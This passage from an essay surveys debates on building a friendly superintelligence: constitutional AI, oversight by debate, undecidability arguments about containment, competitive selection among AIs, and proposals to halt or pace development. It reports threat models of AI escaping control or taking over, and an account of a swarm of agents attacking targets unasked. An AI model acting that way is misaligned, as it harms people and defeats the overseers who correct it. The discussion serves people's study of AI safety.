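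The Singularity Institute's staff disagreed strongly. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel complained that whenever he asked why his work would almost surely kill everyone, somebody told him that a mind picked at random would not care about humans. He replied that nobody was proposing to pick one at random. He wanted to build a mind with a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and bring it into society. Muehlhauser conceded that the view Goertzel was attacking was common at the institute, and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

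In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agreed that much depended on whether a superintelligence would optimize for a goal. Muehlhauser thought it would. He argued that an intelligent system makes plans, so it will look for ways around any rule that obstructs them. Because what humans want is complex and fragile, and humans themselves are confused about it, he thought the machine would almost certainly optimize for something else. Goertzel replied that describing a superhuman mind as an optimizer might be like a dog describing a person as an eating and mating machine. In his view, goals and intelligence depend on each other in practice, whatever is possible in principle. He concluded that both sides had strong intuitions but only weak arguments for them. He believed that OpenCog, his own AI project, would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly,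 but he could only argue that it might.

This is a fair account of the debate as it stood in 2012, but if the arguments are weak on both sides, the two sides still aren't equal, because the person who wants to go ahead puts others at risk. Goertzel observed that society usually asks for much less confidence from people who want to try something than from people who want to stop them. That custom works well for most inventions because their failures usually don't kill bystanders.

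In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Goertzel names three things that people can still influence: the design of the AI's mind, the work it does while learning, and who owns it. He doesn't expect language models to become AGI, and his team is building a system called Hyperon that is supposed to reflect on itself and act as a moral agent. He wants early AGIs to learn from work in education, medicine and science rather than from maximizing one company's profits or one army's victories. He argues that greater intelligence tends to bring wider compassion, but grants that none of this guarantees a good result.

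An obvious weakness of the comparison with children is that upbringing relies on traits they are born with, including a wish for approval and some capacity for sympathy. A lizard raised in the same loving home would learn much less about morality. Goertzel's answer is to build the right dispositions into the architecture. This brings back the problem of design in a milder form, because he only has to design a mind that can be taught good values, rather than one that has them from the start.

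He favors spreading ownership because he thinks thousands or millions of contributors are less likely than a single company to give an AI a narrow and destructive goal. He compares shared ownership to open-source software, which is often safer because many people can inspect it. But people who can inspect an AI's code can also change it, and in 2010 he had said he was much more worried about nasty people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He had also told Muehlhauser that Omohundro's drives would seem to hold if distinct AIs competed for resources, but that he doubted they would. Wide ownership makes such competition more likely, unless the AIs join into the single cooperative network he hopes for.

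### Written principles

The largest AI companies now do something close to what Goertzel recommended, but with language models rather than his own designs. They release a system, study how it behaves, and use what they learn to train the next one. Much of that training starts from written principles.

Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI in 2022. A model answers a difficult request, criticizes its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits the principles, and reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely. People write the principles, but a model does most of the grading, so the method could extend to systems smarter than their makers. A human rater can't judge an answer she doesn't understand, but a model that grades answers can improve along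 with the model that writes them.

The long constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules. The company wants Claude to be honest, kind and useful, but for now it places a higher priority on Claude not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. It sets out whose instructions prevail when those of OpenAI, a business customer and a user conflict. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think through the relevant policies before they answer, on the theory that models that reason better will be better at applying those policies to unforeseen cases.

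Muehlhauser's remark to Hibbard is again the main objection. A model can understand a constitution perfectly, and grade other models by it, without caring about anything in it. A grader may also share the faults of the model it grades, and so fail to mark them down.

Anthropic responds by trying to give Claude two safeguards, good values and a willingness to accept correction. If training fails to instill good values, that willingness should let people fix the mistake, and if the willingness fails, good values should keep Claude from doing harm. If each safeguard had a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail only 1 percent of the time. But the same company instills both in the same network by the same methods, so a flaw that ruins one could easily ruin the other, and the chance of both failing might be much closer to 10 percent.

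### Character

Anthropic also trains its models to have character traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. In the version of this training it described in 2024, the model writes messages relevant to a trait, produces several replies, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. Developers then train the model on the rankings.

The company favors character over rules because a model may learn something broader from a rule than the rule itself. If developers train it always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when that would do the person no good, the model might learn that it is the kind of assistant that protects itself first. Training on good judgment might also affect its behavior more broadly, but for the better. This matters for superintelligence because rules cover only the situations that developers thought of, and a much more capable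 system will encounter many others. Among people, good character usually leads to decent behavior even in situations their parents never mentioned.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that developers are training a model to play a character, and that an actor can play a saint for years without becoming one. Defenders can answer that a network has no actor separate from the character unless training creates one, and that kindness may be the simplest thing for a model to learn if it is rewarded for kindness in millions of varied situations. Experiments that bear on this disagreement have had mixed results so far.

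### AI that does the safety research

Many researchers at these companies don't expect today's methods to work on a superintelligence and hope to use AI to find better ones. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run many copies of it, and have them work out how to align something smarter. The company broke up the team in charge the following year, but researchers still pursue the idea. People would have to align only the first such system themselves. That system would help align a somewhat more capable one, which would help with the next. Omohundro proposed a similar scaffolding with a proof of safety at every level.

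People still have to check an AI's work, and it will become harder to follow. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies partly on what it calls amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. In one form, debate, two copies of a system argue for opposite answers and a human decides between them. The human may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument but able to recognize it when the other copy points it out. Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers described AI agents that question a model and examine its internal workings to find faults that people had planted in it.

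The plan works only if good aims survive every handover from one generation of systems to the next. If each handover has a 99 percent chance of preserving them, the chance that they survive is about 90 percent after ten handovers and about 37 percent after a hundred. These figures assume that the systems never get better at alignment. If the chance of failure instead starts at 5 percent and halves with each generation, because each one is a better researcher than the last, the chance that good aims survive never falls below about 90 percent, however many generations follow. As with Good's intelligence explosion, the outcome depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the problem gets harder.

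People have to manage the first handover without a trustworthy assistant. Critics say this makes the plan circular, since it uses an AI to decide whether to trust an AI. Its defenders answer that they don't need to trust the assistant completely, because checking an idea is usually easier than finding a good one. That is true of a mathematical proof or a program with a clear test, but less so of an argument that a superintelligence will be safe, because the decisive test is to build it.

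## The case that a superintelligence cannot be made friendly

Every plan for a friendly superintelligence assumes that one can exist, which some critics deny. Others say only that nobody could be sure beforehand that a particular machine was friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares make a still weaker claim, that nobody can build a friendly superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

If a friendly superintelligence is impossible, people who want humanity to survive should never build any superintelligence. If one could exist but nobody could recognize it in advance, building a superintelligence would always be a gamble, though perhaps one worth taking. If the problem is only that current techniques fall short, it might be worth waiting for better ones. Writers sometimes prove that nobody can check a machine for friendliness and then wrongly conclude that it can't be friendly.

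The orthogonality thesis makes it hard to argue that a friendly superintelligence is impossible. If one superintelligence could care only about paperclips, another could presumably care about people. Anyone who thinks otherwise has to find a flaw in the idea of friendliness itself, or a reason why friendly machines wouldn't last.

### Programs that judge other programs

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which a given program will do on a given input. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and every input. Suppose somebody had written a checker that could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever and running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. Any checker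 would therefore be wrong about at least one program.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned it into an argument about dangerous machines:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could tell, for any program and any input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful if T ever finishes.
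3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, so Harm's answer would also reveal whether T finishes.
4. No program can reveal that for every T, so Harm can't exist.

They conclude that no single algorithm could contain every possible superintelligence, because it wouldn't always know when to step in.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is much more general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which is easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to harming people and to being superintelligent, so people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived.

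The physicist Matthew Fox disputes this use of the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He finds that it can't in general settle whether we can decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. One reason for doubt is that harm depends on a machine's surroundings as well as its program. The same program might be deadly when controlling a missile and harmless when controlling a toaster. The four steps above don't need Rice's theorem, but they assume that the program has some sure way of harming people.

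Even if the proof is sound, it rules out less than the title suggests. A checker could approve only programs that it can prove harmless. It would reject some safe programs but never approve a dangerous one, which should satisfy anyone worried about extinction.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the search for "busy beavers", the simple programs that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify them at every size. When the paper came out, nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states, which two researchers had found in 1989, could be beaten. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state program runs longer before stopping. People can therefore sometimes settle particular cases of a problem that no algorithm solves in general, but this one took 35 years even though each five-state program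 fits on a single line.

Alfonseca and colleagues also grant that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off events that lead to a nuclear war, yet people still use their phones. They doubt, sensibly but without proof, that the same practical confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence.

### Building something that can be checked

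The standard reply is that a builder only has to write one program whose behavior she can demonstrate, not judge every program anyone might write. "The keyword here is arbitrary," as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) put it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They suggest starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. In the same way, we know that the sum of a million even numbers is even without working it out. Melo and colleagues see their argument as support for Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, who think that provably safe systems are the only path to an AGI people can control.

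An ordinary neural network avoids the halting problem because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and so always finishes. In principle, someone could try every input and check every output, but there are too many to test in practice. An input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values. For 1,000 bits, about the length of a text message, that is roughly 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

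Melo and colleagues accept that this is hopeless in practice and propose a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, so that every final output satisfies the judge. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. It has to predict what a newly designed drug would do to a patient, for example, or predict the consequences of a superintelligence's plan for the economy nearly as well as the superintelligence does.

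The guarantee can also fail when someone runs the network in a loop, as an agent that acts, looks at the result and acts again. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues point out that such an agent might never stop, and that the judge's standard for a single output doesn't automatically cover the whole system. They would force the agent to stop after a limited number of steps, which they acknowledge would reduce what it could do. This would be a significant loss, because the most useful AI systems of 2026 are agents that work for long stretches.

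The reply succeeds against anyone who says that computability theory rules out a provably safe AI. It helps much less with large trained networks, because harmlessness, unlike evenness, does not pass from the parts to the whole. Every multiplication inside a network is harmless, yet the network may still design a weapon. Training sets the billions of values inside it, and nobody knows how to prove from those values that the network won't hurt people. Someone could perhaps build a superintelligence out of parts they understood, but no one has shown how. This is a good reason to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about current techniques, but it doesn't support the view that every technique must fail.

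### Machines that rewrite themselves

Even if someone proved a machine safe, the proof would cover only that version of it, and an intelligence explosion requires machines that redesign themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no general method can extend such a proof in advance to the machine's later versions.

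He reaches this conclusion by applying Rice's theorem a second time. Some safe programs will stay safe after their next rewrite, and some won't. Under certain technical conditions, this difference depends only on what the program computes, so no algorithm can detect it in every case. He also doesn't think a supervising AI would help. A supervisor much weaker than the machine would miss things, and one strong enough to catch everything would need its own supervisor. This is a problem for the hope that each generation of AI can check that the next is safe.

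Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system's safety can be permanently certified only once its behavior has stopped changing. This seems too strong, because a program could keep improving at chess forever without changing the filter that checks whether its moves are legal, and one proof about the filter would cover every later version. He allows that his theorem might not apply to a machine restricted to a small set of permitted rewrites, though the restriction would somewhat limit its self-improvement. He also says that his result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

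A machine that cared about people would try to ensure that its successor cared about them too, just as Omohundro's chess robot protects its goal of playing chess when it redesigns itself. But it would have to predict how its successor would behave, and the theorem limits machines as much as it limits us. It could make only the changes it could prove safe, but it would then improve more slowly than a machine that didn't require proof.

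### Yampolskiy's case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that nobody can control a superintelligence. In 2012 he advised never letting an AI out of confinement. He has since collected a wide range of impossibility results, many of them in Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021).

One of these results, unexplainability, is that for some of an intelligent system's decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. A related result is that no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation. Both are plausible, but people rarely need complete accuracy. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that a drug won't kill him without explaining all its chemistry. The trouble with a superintelligence is that someone would have to understand it well enough to give a similar assurance.

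In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy also argues by contradiction that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. If people could predict all of its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the machine, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than people. He gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers knew its goal but not which move it would make on each turn.

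They could still usefully predict that it would play to win. In the same way, someone who had a reliably friendly superintelligence could predict that it wouldn't kill her, even if everything else it did surprised her. So the proof doesn't show that friendliness is impossible. Unpredictability does make friendliness harder to test, because a tester who can't foresee what a machine will do can't be sure of having tried the situations that matter.

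His broadest claim, uncontrollability, is that humanity can't remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy say the same is true of any sufficiently complex agent that someone tries to control explicitly, including a human. That makes the claim more believable and less alarming. We can't fully control our neighbors, but we live with them because most are decent and none could defeat everyone else. A superintelligence might be able to, so people would have to rely entirely on its decency.

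This is a strong objection to building an obedient superintelligence. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's original plan, since he wanted a Friendly AI to have good aims of its own and didn't require it to take orders. If Yampolskiy is right, humanity will lose control of any superintelligence it builds, but whether humanity would also die out depends on the superintelligence's aims.

Melo and colleagues read the results that Brcic and Yampolskiy collected as applying to arbitrary AI systems, so their reply applies here too. It also applies to a more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, in which Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. That may be true, but an AI could be unpredictable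 in many ways and we could still predict whether it would kill people.

### Friendly to whom?

Another argument for impossibility is that people want incompatible things. A machine therefore can't be friendly to all of them, and "friendly" may have no single meaning.

Even a fair procedure for combining people's wishes can break down. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla are choosing among three futures: keeping the world much as it is, enhancing everyone, and settling the stars. They rank them as follows:

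| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | keep | enhance | settle |
| Second | enhance | settle | keep |
| Third | settle | keep | enhance |
| Worst | extinction | extinction | extinction |

Two of the three prefer keeping the world as it is to enhancing everyone, two prefer enhancing everyone to settling the stars, and two prefer settling the stars to keeping the world as it is. Whichever future the machine picks, a majority would rather have another one. Brcic and Yampolskiy mention several impossibility theorems about competing objectives, and add that the problem, which parliaments also face, isn't peculiar to AI.

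Values also change. A superintelligence that had enforced the majority morality of 1700 would have protected slavery. One that followed people's values as they changed would have enormous influence over what people came to want, and might steer them toward wishes that are easy to satisfy. Fox doubts that anyone can state human wishes precisely enough for a machine to interpret them faithfully, though he thinks this may be unnecessary if machines learn what people want, as Stuart Russell proposes. Coherent extrapolated volition, probably the most ambitious target anyone has proposed, was an attempt to deal with all these problems at once.

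A less ambitious target avoids much of the difficulty. The bottom row of the table is the same for everyone, so a machine that only had to avoid that outcome wouldn't need to settle the dispute over the rows above it. Fox calls a list of wishes with overwhelming support a "partial solution" to the problem of what we want from intelligent machines, and suggests that it might include keeping some control over them. A machine that prevented extinction and otherwise left people's options open would let them keep arguing and changing their minds.

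But "leaving options open" isn't a neutral instruction. If one country wants to build a rival superintelligence and its neighbors want to prevent that, any choice the machine makes closes an option for somebody. The Cosmists also might not rank extinction among the worst outcomes. Still, disagreement about the best future is a poor reason to think that no acceptable one exists. Getting a machine to pursue that more modest target remains an engineering problem, as it would be for any target.

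### Selection among machines

Suppose somebody solves the engineering problem and builds a friendly superintelligence. Other developers may build less friendly ones, and those may spread faster.

Berglas imagined machines competing to copy themselves once people no longer chose which ones to copy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks the process can start while people are still choosing, because many developers make different systems and competition determines which kinds become common. One objection is that people are breeding these systems, as they bred dogs, and will breed them to be nice. Hendrycks answers that developers under competitive pressure choose what keeps them in business over what they would ideally like, so he sees little difference here between artificial and natural selection.

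The traits that spread need not involve malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls an AI's behavior selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. An AI can do that without knowing what a human is. For example, an AI that helps engineers design a more capable successor that people find harder to understand has acted selfishly in this sense, even if the engineers are pleased with the result.

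Even a small competitive advantage can let unfriendly systems overtake friendly ones if it lasts. Suppose 99 percent of systems are friendly, but the unfriendly 1 percent gain users 10 percent faster in each round of competition. After about 48 rounds, half of all systems are unfriendly, since 1.1⁴⁸ is roughly 97. Starting with a larger share of friendly systems only delays this. But if laws or customers penalize unfriendly systems by more than 10 percent a round, the friendly ones extend their lead. The argument therefore depends on which kind of system competition rewards over the long run.

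In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) offers some evidence on both sides. He notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, largely because a crash is immediate, visible and terrible for business. Markets did much worse with asbestos and air pollution, where the harm came slowly or fell on people outside the transaction. An AI that insults its users is like a plane crash because the problem is obvious at once and bad for business, but one that slowly makes its makers dependent on it is more like asbestos.

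Nielsen thinks the idea of a powerful and stably aligned AI system is "an oxymoron". He compares aligning one to making fire-safe matches, since somebody will always make ordinary ones. His example is Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left out training data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. They released the model openly, so he thinks anyone could almost certainly undo this by training it further. He would rather make the world resistant to dangerous systems, as building codes make it resistant to fire. He expects civilization to have to solve the alignment problem "over and over again", and says even posthuman successors would have to worry about their own.

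The comparison with matches fits today's open models well. But unlike a match, a friendly superintelligence that arrived first and pulled far ahead might be able to prevent unfriendly ones, which would end selection among machines. That outcome is much more likely after a hard takeoff than after a gradual one with many competitors. It would also give a single machine power over what everybody else may build, so its friendliness would have to be very reliable.

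Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, they call perfect alignment unattainable and recommend competing AIs with different or only partly overlapping goals. These rivals might keep any one machine from taking over, as rival powers sometimes keep each other from conquering a small country. But small countries have also suffered badly when their neighbors fought or agreed to divide them up.

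## The call to halt general AI development

If current techniques can't produce a friendly superintelligence, people could agree not to build one until they have better techniques, or not to build one at all. But a single superintelligence anywhere could endanger everyone, so a halt works only if nearly everyone observes it. Its advocates therefore have to explain who would enforce it and how.

### Relinquishment

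Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for a halt in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might be able to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ could spread around the world after one accident. Joy also thought these new dangers might require little more than knowledge, whereas a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial effort. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people would stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge.

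His main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up on its own in 1969, and an international ban followed in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program, which makes the precedent weaker than it sounds.

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected relinquishment on that scale, for the same reasons he opposed any general ban. He accepted a "fine-grained" version. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build a machine that can copy itself in the wild, but continue their other work. This works when engineers can separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones. That is harder with AI, because the general intelligence developers want to build is itself the dangerous ability.

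Berglas, who expected competition among machines to leave no room for people, suggested restricting computing power, because very few companies can make advanced processors, whereas anyone can write a program in secret. When he circulated the idea, around 2008, restrictions would have disrupted ordinary computer use, because the same processors ran everybody's spreadsheets and games. They would be less disruptive now that the most capable AI runs on specialized chips that few private individuals own.

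### Yudkowsky's reversal

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for far too little, as he explained a week later in *Time* under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

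He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war, because a nuclear war would leave survivors.

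This reversed his old principle of Nonsuppression. In 2000 he had wanted superintelligence early, partly as a protection against other weapons. Once he expected it to kill everyone, he argued that no one should ever be allowed to build it with current methods. He had long worried that outlaws would ignore a ban, and the airstrikes he proposed were meant to deal with that problem.

### What people are asking for

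The 2023 letter asked for a pause of fixed length, which raised the question of how to use the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the proposal made little sense then, because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

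Others want a ban that lasts until somebody shows that superintelligence is safe. The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The initial signatories, listed in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of 2025.

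The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent don't want a race to superintelligence. But the poll found that 5 percent support the present lack of regulation, and people in the other 95 percent may want regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing superintelligence.

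The second condition partly provides the consent that Häggström found missing from Bostrom's paper. The first doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how broad it must be. Stuart Russell, who signed the call, said it is not a ban in the usual sense, just a requirement for adequate safety measures. But if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, nobody could ever meet that requirement.

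Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to demand such a ban. According to the official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

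The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This definition is closer to AGI than to superintelligence in the usual sense. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the ban would cover systems already in use. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a somewhat narrower test, under which a system must exceed human cognitive ability or be capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

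### Slowing down instead

Some people who take the danger seriously want to slow AI development rather than halt it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described how things might go badly, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the project's researchers doubt that people can prevent superintelligence altogether. They recommend a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries working openly toward superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, wants the companies to disclose everything except the trained models' internal values, so that outsiders can check their work.

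AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" the same month, and Amodei adopted the phrase for his September essay. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing does not mean halting.

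In November, Amodei (2026) made this more concrete in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law that would slow AI down. One provision, summarized in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help create its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

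Häggström was almost speechless at the 14 days. He had earlier compared the situation to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 when the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After reading the second essay, he revised Amodei's speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

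He optimistically assumes that it would take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach the critical level once AI was fully improving itself. Under the company's own promise, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days might add between 12 and 18 months, which is at least close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

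Amodei's case for slowing down also weakens one of his reasons for not stopping. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong. If so, researchers would have plenty to study during a halt, though he says they would not have in 2023. He still objects that authoritarian states might build AI first, that people would lose its benefits, and that careful developers can make it safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the last point without arguing for it.

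OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes a policy stricter than slowing AI development but short of banning it. It recommends limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if the superintelligence is perfectly aligned. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The company suggests measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Perplexity doesn't measure what a model would do with its abilities, so OpenAI would also require evidence that people can monitor the model.

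### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has worked out the most detailed plan for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would limit the computing power developers can use for training and restrict research that lets them do more with it.

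The limits on training are measured in FLOP, the total number of elementary arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit would prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use existing models.

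To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. It would look for existing ones through mandatory reporting, intelligence work, electricity records, whistleblowers and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

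A cache that small might be tolerable because training on it would be slow. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, and real training runs achieve perhaps half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But 160 hidden chips would take less than five months, so the inspectors could not safely miss many.

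Inspectors at a monitored facility would have to tell training from ordinary use. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes several possible methods. One is to allow only slow connections between groups of chips. The groups constantly exchange updates to the model during a large training run, but exchange little data when they only answer users' questions, so slow connections would cripple training and leave ordinary use mostly unaffected. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the work elsewhere and check that the results match. Scher admits that this research is at an early stage. Chips that report on their own activity would be ideal, but a government that owns them might be able to tamper with them.

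The research restrictions would cover work that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the inspectors. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher says banning AI research sounds crazy to many people but is "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid some research. He calls verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points.

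If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. They could then escalate to "other means" of disrupting its work. In his talk, Scher lists destroying infrastructure as one possibility.

The treaty would end when its leaders judged that AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that before then, alignment researchers should have had years of success and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think this could take decades. The demand for consensus is sensible, but researchers would have to reach it without testing their methods on anything much more capable than today's models, so cautious people could always find a reason to wait longer.

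### Would the work go underground?

Building the largest AI systems takes a whole industry, whereas Joy's germs need little more than a laboratory. Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data center with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a fair-sized town, and its construction is visible from satellites.

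This is a good answer to the claim that banning AI would be like banning alcohol, but it is less reassuring about small facilities, which Scher is unsure anyone could find, and about large ones that governments want to hide. Scher and colleagues think governments probably haven't built large secret facilities yet, and they see that as a reason to act before any government starts.

### Would rivals cheat?

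Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if everyone else did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. None of them can meet that condition alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained the others, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

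Scher replies that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would give its owner no advantage. It would kill the people who built it too, so no government would gain from cheating. That is true if the danger is certain, but if it isn't, a government's choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do.

Suppose a government values a successful superintelligence of its own at +10, a rival's at −20 and a catastrophe at −100. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe whether one country builds or both do, and that it would have an even chance of winning a race. Its expected results are then:

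| | Rival halts | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It halts | 0 | −28 |
| It builds | −1 | −14.5 |

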